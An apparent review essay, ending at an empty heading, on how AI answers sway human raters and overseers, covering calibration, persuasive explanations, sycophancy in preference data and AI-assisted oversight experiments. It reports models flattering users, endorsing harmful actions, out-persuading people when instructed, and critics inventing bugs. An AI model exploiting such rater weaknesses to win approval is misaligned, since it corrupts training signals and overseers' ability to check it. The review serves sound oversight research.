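Suppose an AI labels 100 verdicts "90% sure" but only 60 of them are right. A rater who is right 75% of the time on her own, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, believes the labels. By the formula for disagreements given earlier, she concludes that the AI is right in 0.225/0.30, or 75%, of the cases where they disagree, so she switches to its answers. The true figure is 0.15/0.45, or 33%. They disagree on 45 items, and by switching on all of them she corrects 15 mistakes and makes 30 new ones, which lowers her score from 75 to 60. This is informational influence, and her only mistake was to believe the labels. If the labels had been "60% sure", the same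 reasoning would have led her to keep her own answers.

The usual measure of this problem is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

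In the example there is one bin, and the error is |0.90 − 0.60| = 0.30.

An AI's confidence helps a rater decide which verdicts to check only if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. An AI that labels everything "75% sure" and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its labels are the same for right and wrong answers. Suppose instead that the AI is right on 90% of one half of the items and 60% of the other, and labels them "90% sure" and "60% sure". A rater who is right 75% of the time on each half can follow the AI on the first half and keep her own answers on the second. She then scores 82.5%, while she or the AI alone would score 75%. If the AI labels everything "90% sure", she follows it on every item and scores 75%.

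*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's uncertainty from its answers. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models assigned internally, which users normally don't see.

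The score for each set of numbers is how often the right answer had the higher confidence in pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong. On the exam questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

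In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw the same answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" added. Their confidence rose with each step. To simulate an AI that words its doubts accurately, Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

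But participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Most of them did not know enough to replace an answer they now doubted. On questions where they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. An honest warning is most useful to an overseer who can check the answer or pass it to someone who knows more.

These models are old, and the size of the gap depends on the model, so the scores may not describe current systems. People's reaction to "I am sure" probably doesn't depend much on which model wrote it.

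### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Longer explanations also made people more confident. Steyvers and colleagues compared bare statements of about nine words, short explanations, and long explanations with a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Confidence rose with each increase in length, but people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.54) than people who read the bare statements (0.57). People apparently took length as a sign of quality.

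Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations in a task similar to a rater's. Eighty online workers, in five groups of 16, judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. Some workers saw only the claim, some saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on those passages. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims.

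| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |

Overall, people judged claims about as accurately with the explanations as with the passages (74% and 73% correct), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But they spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that the wrong ones didn't make them suspicious. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

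No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the verdict itself may have caused part of the drop to 35%. People followed ChatGPT's wrong answers less when it argued both for and against a claim and gave no verdict. But that condition removed both the one-sided explanation and the verdict, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

A larger experiment, whose law-school questions Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, better isolates the effect of explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the law-school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people and paid a bonus for correct answers. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its numerical confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation,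 either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the law-school questions. Each condition had around 100 people.

Explanations did not raise overall accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when the AI gave only its confidence and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. But on beer reviews and law-school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people accepted its answer more often in both cases.

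In the law-school task, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same concise tone. An argument for a wrong option gives the reader a reason to accept it unless she can spot the flaw, and someone who could easily do that might not have needed help.

Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had got those reviews right, so the AI's mistakes were obvious. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing these errors. If so, fluent explanations are most dangerous when the overseer can't see the error herself, which is also when she most needs help.

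### When someone tells the AI to persuade

Nobody had instructed the AIs in these experiments to change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instructed recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to do so. In their first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

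Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses, moved people 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. The AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a fourth experiment, the AI increased donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers increased them by 7 pence.

Confident language does not explain the AI's persuasive advantage, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, although it also hedged less. The amount of text and factual claims it produced is a better explanation. The AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.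 Because the limit also reduced the number of words and the pace, the comparison doesn't prove that making fewer claims removed the advantage, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

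Other experiments confirm that current models persuade well in conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Knowing that an AI wrote a message may not make it less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert, even though most people believed the label.

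Covert persuasion during ordinary use is much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had 3,160 American voters use a chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a hypothetical ballot proposal for monthly payments, those shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

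The covert chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it do so. When it did, its remarks were brief, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity alone does not explain why the covert chatbot had a weaker effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive its arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Timing may account for some of the gap, since Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old.

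Chatbots also don't necessarily mislead people who use them to look things up. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people in Britain researched political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. The results suggest that a shift to AI may not increase belief in misinformation.

### From voters to raters

Most of Velez and colleagues' participants avoided the AI's arguments, but a rater can't, because her job is to read the AI's output, so the open conversation is the closer comparison. But the 21 points do not estimate how many errors she would miss. Opinions on basic income have no agreed correct answer, and someone who changes her mind after hearing new facts may be reasoning well. Giving more to charity isn't an error either. The AIs in the persuasion experiments were also instructed to persuade people, and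 an AI whose answers she rates normally isn't.

A rater has some protection that those participants lacked, because her employer pays her to find false statements and nobody had asked them to look for any. How much this helps depends on whether she checks. Kim and colleagues' participants were free to search the web, but those who had an AI answer in front of them seldom did. Checking is also slow. Si and colleagues' participants needed two and a half minutes per claim with Wikipedia passages, and at that rate verifying 37 claims would take more than an hour and a half. An AI that gives very detailed answers can therefore leave even a conscientious rater with more claims than she has time to check, whether or not anyone designed it to persuade.

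Persuasion fades, but too slowly to help someone rating an AI's answers. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A rater records her score within minutes of reading the answer, and developers may train a model on that score long before she has reason to reconsider it.

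## Do the human ratings used in training reward assertive and agreeable answers?

When a rater compares two chatbot answers, the text she is judging may itself influence her, without any separate AI verdict. If confident or flattering wording leads her to rate an answer higher than its content merits, the reward model is still trained on her choice as if it reflected quality. Two studies from 2023 started research on this, using models that are now long out of date.

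### Assertive answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied how sure answers sounded by giving the models instructions that raters couldn't see. Some told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and others told them to be cautious and uncertain. One group of paid crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and another scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the models actually made, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

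Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not strictly unbiased, but those checks are probably more accurate than the crowdworkers' quick judgements.

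Assertive answers also got higher quality scores (r = 0.68). This doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the scores, because a good answer may also seem more assertive to people. Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer had the largest effect, and factual errors had a much smaller one.

### Agreeable answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in hh-rlhf, a set of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic had collected to train its models. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted this model to the choices:

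P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. Each α is how much that feature counts. The model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as well as a much larger preference model trained on the same data.

Even the strongest feature changed the probability that raters preferred an answer by only about six percentage points, which turns an even choice into roughly 56:44. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

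In a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and crowdworkers chose between an answer that agreed and one that explained the mistake. To make the agreeing answers convincing, Sharma and colleagues picked the best of 4,096 attempts for each one. Crowdworkers mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2. It ranked the agreeing answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, and on the hardest misconceptions it ranked the agreeing answer above an explained correction 45% of the time.

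Users are often right, so neither analysis of hh-rlhf choices nor a simple count of agreement shows whether the agreement was a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader on three datasets to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In hh-rlhf, crowdworkers choose as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, real users vote on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries.

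The percentages below follow from their results. They cover only pairs in which the two answers differed on the given measure, so 50% means no preference.

| Dataset | Preferred the more agreeable answer | Preferred the answer that wrongly agreed | Preferred the answer that wrongly disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 52% | 50% | 39% |

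The preference for agreement is weak, and almost absent in Community Alignment. More worryingly, the last two columns show that raters penalised answers that wrongly contradicted the user, but not answers that wrongly agreed. A model trained on such choices incurs little penalty for agreeing when it is uncertain whether the user is right.

These numbers are approximate. Other AI graders' judgments matched the main grader's only moderately on which answers wrongly agreed with the user, and random grading mistakes would pull the percentages towards 50%. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers also usually came from different models, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways.

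The averages also hide large differences between topics. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 3.4 points in hh-rlhf and slightly negative in Community Alignment. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that, across 1,404 requests for personal advice, preferred answers had more emotional validation and more indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's view of the situation.

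Existing preference data doesn't separate agreement from the other things that make an answer good or bad. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate such features by rewriting the same answer to be more flattering, longer, vaguer, more list-like or fuller of jargon. They collected human judgements on 100 pairs for each feature. People chose the flattering version only about half the time, while AI judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Averaged over the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the exaggerated version (r = −0.12), so padding and flattery alone don't seem to make people prefer an answer.

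The flattery was blatant, though. One rewritten answer included "It's truly amazing how perfectly exercise aligns with optimal health outcomes". A rater who dismisses flattery like that might still reward an answer that agrees more subtly, by leaving out an objection.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers more than 100,000 comparisons up to June 2026, reports that people reward substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that the pooled ratings still teach sycophancy. Both can be true, because even a small reward for flattery encourages a model to add it wherever doing so doesn't reduce substance. Prolific sells access to paid raters, so it has a commercial interest in how people see such data. Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that three open models were already sycophantic before preference training,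 which raised their sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons.

### When the advice is about you

Many paid raters judge answers to someone else's question. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) instead studied people who received advice about their own behaviour, real or imagined.

They first compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, with human advisers, and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, not a ratio, because it matches the average of three results. On general requests for advice, the models exceeded the human rate of 39% by 48, so on this reading they affirmed about 87% of the actions. The models sided with the writer in 51% of Reddit posts chosen because the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the human rate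 was zero. The models endorsed 47% of harmful actions.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In the first two, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

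People who got the endorsing replies rated themselves 1.0 to 2.0 points more in the right and 0.5 to 1.5 points less willing to make amends, on seven-point scales. They also rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and said they were more likely to return to it. In the two experiments with imagined disputes, people therefore gave better ratings to advice that most of the Reddit community would have called wrong, but in the third, nobody knew who had been at fault.

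Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the preference is a difference between groups, not a choice between two answers. Cheng and colleagues had found that people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so they compared endorsement only with disapproval. With no neutral reply for comparison, the preference may come more from participants marking down criticism than from their rewarding flattery.

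People often choose a sycophantic AI when they can compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When they had to pick one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

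More flattery does not always earn better ratings, but people may rate a model lower when it puts accuracy before agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants gave the version instructed to put accuracy first the lowest marks for respect and satisfaction. Its average for respect was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version gave correct final answers to 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

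Neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the unmodified model, which was already quite agreeable. As in the preference data, people penalised disagreement more clearly than they rewarded extra agreement. The instructions also changed the AI's tone, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked the tone.

### Persuaded, pleased or unable to check

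A rater may prefer a wrong but agreeable answer because its argument has convinced her, because she likes being agreed with, or because she cannot check it and takes confident, polished writing as a sign of quality. Being convinced is informational influence, and so is relying on style, since she treats the writing as evidence. Enjoying agreement is not conformity, because the AI has matched her opinion and she has not changed it, but it can distort training data just as much.

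Each explanation predicts something different:

| Test | She is convinced | She likes agreement | She relies on style |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer agrees with a stranger, not with her | Preference remains | Preference disappears | Preference remains |
| She gets good sources and time to read them | Preference shrinks | Preference remains | Preference shrinks |
| Someone asks her privately whether the claim is true | She says yes | She may say no | She is unsure |
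| The answer sounds confident but gives no argument | Preference shrinks | Preference remains if it agrees with her | Preference remains |

The experiment with misconceptions gives little support to the idea that raters simply enjoy agreement. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, although some may have shared them. They also had no internet access and made worse choices when the misconceptions were harder. Their choices alone can't show whether they were convinced or just guessing from style.

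The results of Hosking and colleagues fit better with raters relying on style. Their raters agreed with one another much less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), which suggests that facts were hard to check. When shown an answer to a different question, raters marked it as less factual as well as less relevant, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. They seem to have formed an overall impression and let it affect their other ratings.

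The best evidence that people prefer agreement comes from advice about their own behaviour. People in the Science study gave higher ratings to replies that took their side, whereas raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment were indifferent to flattery meant for someone else. But the people in the Science study also became more convinced that they were right, so their ratings may partly reflect having been persuaded by the advice. Style probably mattered less, since Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human-like tone did not change how right people felt.

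A single experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would show the same pair of answers to people who share the user's opinion and people who hold the opposite one, give half of each group reliable sources, and then ask everyone what they believe.

### Paid raters and ordinary users

If people's liking for agreement affects their ratings most when the advice is personal, paid raters who judge strangers' conversations should be less swayed by agreement than ordinary users. The difference between hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena on false moral claims fits this, but the datasets also differ in their questions and users. However, paid raters may know less about the subject than the person who asked, and they have less reason to care about the answer.

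Working conditions also limit how much a rater can check. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per comparison, at an effective rate of $15 an hour, which gave raters four minutes to read two answers, choose one and write a justification. At the pace of Si and colleagues' participants, that left time to check perhaps one claim. This was an academic study that limited each person to three comparisons, and someone who rates answers all day may check even less.

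Raters also depend on the client's approval. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited only raters with approval rates of at least 99% and warned that they could not accept careless work, while Hosking and colleagues required 100%. These conditions discourage carelessness, but they also put normative pressure on raters to choose the answer they think the client wants.

Raters can end up rewarding agreement because of their guidelines, even if no one intended it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading criteria for "social harmony", a value they picked because it seemed likely to cause trouble. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the criteria rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The criteria were for an AI judge, but human raters who followed them would reward the same answers.

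People disagree a great deal even when given the same instructions. Prolific reports that attempts to predict which answer a person will prefer reach no more than 66% accuracy, and that demographics explain only about 1% of the differences in people's judgments. Recruiting a pool that matches the population by age or sex may therefore do little to change its ratings. The contrast between Community Alignment and the other two datasets suggests that who takes part and what they are asked to do can still matter.

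Some raters may also ask a chatbot which answer is better. This is hard to detect, because a choice copied from a chatbot looks like any other, and a chatbot can write the justification too. It would skew ratings towards flattery, because AI judges choose flattering answers more often than people do. For example, if people chose the flattering answer 50% of the time and a chatbot chose it 80% of the time, the share of ratings favouring flattery would rise from 50% to 57.5% if a quarter of raters copied the chatbot.

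## What happens to raters who see an AI's verdict before giving their own?

Some raters may ask a chatbot for help without telling anyone, but AI companies also give their raters AI help. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT improves, its mistakes become harder for raters to spot. Using AI to help people judge AI is called scalable or amplified oversight. The help can be a critique of the answer, a set of sources, or a verdict.

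*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, which include AI assistance for raters. The main danger it describes is that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would leave little point in having a rater.

### Reviewers who start from an AI's critique

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. They tested it on code with known bugs, some that contractors had inserted on purpose and others that earlier raters had caught in ordinary work. Contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed code. Some worked alone, while others started from a review that CriticGPT had already filled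 in and could delete, edit or add comments.

Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments missed fewer serious problems than those who worked alone, and other contractors preferred the assisted reviews more than 60% of the time. The reviewers often deleted some of the comments rather than accepting them all. Their reviews contained more invented bugs and petty complaints than unaided reviews did, but fewer than CriticGPT's own. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel an answer after seeing a bug the model made up.

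McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem with an answer, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time.

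Much of this difference probably reflects real errors that the first rater missed. However, the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT faulted, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. The comparison also has no independent check on which second opinions were right, so some contractors may have accepted a complaint that was wrong. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce consistent biases into ratings, which could make the trained model worse. They considered it too expensive to test this by training models on ratings made with and without critiques.

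Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT was unsuitable for practical use. They trained a later code reviewer at OpenAI to raise fewer false alarms, even if it missed some real bugs. Programmers change their code after 52.7% of its comments. Trębacz and colleagues consider over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

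### Ten versions of the same screen

CriticGPT's reviewers saw either a whole critique or nothing, so the experiment can't show which part of the critique improved their work and which part misled them. Jain and colleagues separated the parts. To check a sentence, their assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split it into claims, searched the web, picked out exact quotes, explained how they related to each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the percentage of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

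The AI was more accurate than individual raters overall, but the raters' majority vote beat it on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Jain and colleagues therefore used the majority vote for those 280 sentences and kept the AI's verdict for the other 1,638, which raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. They chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

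This division of labour gives people the sentences on which the AI's advice is worst. To find out what help, if any, would still be useful there, Jain and colleagues ran an experiment with ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help. One saw only the search results, and another saw the search results with the selected quotes (the "evidence"). Six saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two complete write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Everyone who had help saw on-screen warnings that it could be misleading.

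The table shows each group's accuracy on the 280 sentences, split by whether the AI's verdict was right. Results for groups that never saw the verdict are split the same way. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from raters who had no help.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear difference | No clear difference |
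| Search results and evidence | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear difference) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear difference |
| Verdict | Better | No clear difference |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% (better) | About 45% (worse) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two opposed write-ups | No clear difference | No clear difference |

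The 45% is estimated from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Raters without help were 67.3% accurate, and the difference could be due to chance. Seeing the AI's verdict and its reasoning raised raters' accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3% (p = 0.023). This benefit is less certain than the harm from verdicts with reasoning (p < 0.001), because nine comparisons with the same baseline could produce at least one result as strong as p = 0.023 by chance up to about 19% of the time.

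Evidence did no detectable harm, probably in part because raters had to draw their own conclusions from it. Jain and colleagues point out that the AI's quotes may also have been sound even when its verdict was wrong, because the mistake could have come later, in its reasoning. Their assistant was also meant to check the sentence honestly. The experiment didn't test an AI that selects quotes to support a false claim, which might mislead raters even without showing a verdict.

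Showing raters the two opposed write-ups removed both the harm and the benefit. These raters were right 64.9% of the time overall, slightly less often than raters without help. They may have ignored the text, which was twice as long as in any other version. Jain and colleagues hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, so this is weak evidence against using debates between AIs to help raters.

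### Were the raters persuaded or just saving effort?

The AI's confidence on these sentences was never above 62%, which gave raters a good reason to ignore its verdict. A rater who knew that people judged these sentences more accurately than the AI should have kept her own answer. But when the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and confidence were less accurate than unaided raters. They may not have known how accurate they were on their own, but it is hard to call their trust in the AI sensible.

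Paying raters for accuracy should make them more careful if they follow the AI mainly to avoid work. Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus, equal to their hourly pay, for getting at least 80% of ratings right. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict still had about two-thirds lower odds of being right on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus.

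Raters also spent longer on each sentence with every form of help, so most of them were probably reading the material before they answered. The results fit informational influence better than an attempt to save effort. A verdict alone did no significant harm, but a verdict with reasons did, as one would expect if raters took the reasons as evidence. Normative influence would be harder to detect here, because Jain and colleagues didn't vary whether anyone would see a rater disagree with the AI.

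The experiment doesn't provide a self-reliance rate because nobody in the assisted groups answered before seeing the AI's work. Some raters who answered incorrectly may never have formed a judgement of their own.

### Practised raters had more to lose

Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of raters, who had become better at the task. Without help, they now rated 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Showing them evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence score, lowered their accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). The same display without the confidence score had no significant effect.

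The AI's verdicts were exactly as good as before, but they were now replacing better human judgement. The 70.0% score is close to the 69.8% that less practised raters had scored with a similar display that lacked the confidence score. Practice seems to have helped people much less when they could see the AI's conclusion.

Practice may also explain most of the two-point gain in the study's best result. When Jain and colleagues combined the AI's confident verdicts with the majority vote of raters who had seen evidence, accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. But the unaided ratings came from the first round, and the raters who saw evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds. When practised raters did both versions, the figures were 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence.

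A developer who tested an assistant only on new raters could miss this change. The assistant might be useful in the first month and harmful by the sixth, even if it stays the same.

### Two likely answers instead of one verdict

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested AI help on a much wider range of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Rishub Jain, who co-led the Google DeepMind study, also directed this one, so the two teams are not entirely independent. The nine datasets included exam questions, logic puzzles, long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI, GPT-5-mini, got 98.3% of one dataset right, so the researchers dropped that dataset and tested the help on the other eight.

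From these, they picked the items where the AI was least confident. One group of participants answered alone, and another first saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| Items | Number | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with two suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All | 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The AI alone scored 37.7%, about the same as people who saw suggestions. The improvement was statistically significant on items the AI got right (p = 0.006) but not on items it got wrong (p = 0.21). After accounting for the number of items of each kind, about two-thirds of the overall gain came from items the AI got right.

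Participants adopted one of the AI's suggestions 77% of the time on items it got right and 61% on items it got wrong. On the items it got wrong, participants who took a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, presumably because the AI's second answer was sometimes correct, while those who gave their own answer were right 28.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude that people relied on the AI too much. They may be right, but people who worked alone got four-fifths of these items wrong, and some of them probably made the AI's mistakes without seeing its answers. People who worked alone could also use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so the comparison may understate the effect of AI answers.

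Xu and colleagues read through individual items and found that suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for example by telling people what to look for in a long story. On tedious items, people used wrong suggestions as a shortcut. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right, so offering a second suggestion may encourage less independent thought than it appears to.

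### Why one study found harm and the other didn't

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) interprets the two studies together to mean that showing people a model's answers makes them rely on it too much on exactly the items where their own judgement matters most, and that showing evidence without a verdict avoids this. The Google DeepMind results support this directly, but those of Xu and colleagues support it only partly, since their participants did no worse with the AI's wrong answers than without them.

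The difference probably comes from how accurate raters were without the AI. On the items the AI got wrong, unaided raters were right 61.5% of the time in the Google DeepMind study, compared with 19.3% in the study by Xu and colleagues. Raters who would usually be wrong anyway lose little accuracy by following a wrong verdict. The format also matters, because following a wrong verdict on a yes-or-no question guarantees a wrong answer, while a rater who sees two candidate answers can still pick the right one.

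In both studies, people's accuracy depended more on whether the AI was right when they saw its verdict first. Without help, raters at Google DeepMind were 10 percentage points more accurate on sentences the AI got right than on those it got wrong. When they saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, the gap was about 41 points. For Xu and colleagues' participants, the gap grew from 24 to 36 points. This can raise or lower overall accuracy, depending on how good the AI is compared with the person, but either way the person becomes less useful as a check on the AI.

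The suggestions may also have made people's mistakes more alike. Xu and colleagues collected at least three answers per item and calculated majority votes. Voting raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2% among people working alone but hardly changed it among people who saw suggestions (38.3% and 38.5%), as one would expect if the same wrong suggestion misled several people at once. With only 122 items, this difference could be chance. Voting still helped the Google DeepMind raters who saw only evidence, raising their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 75.1% to 84.5%.

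### When the AI decides what people look at

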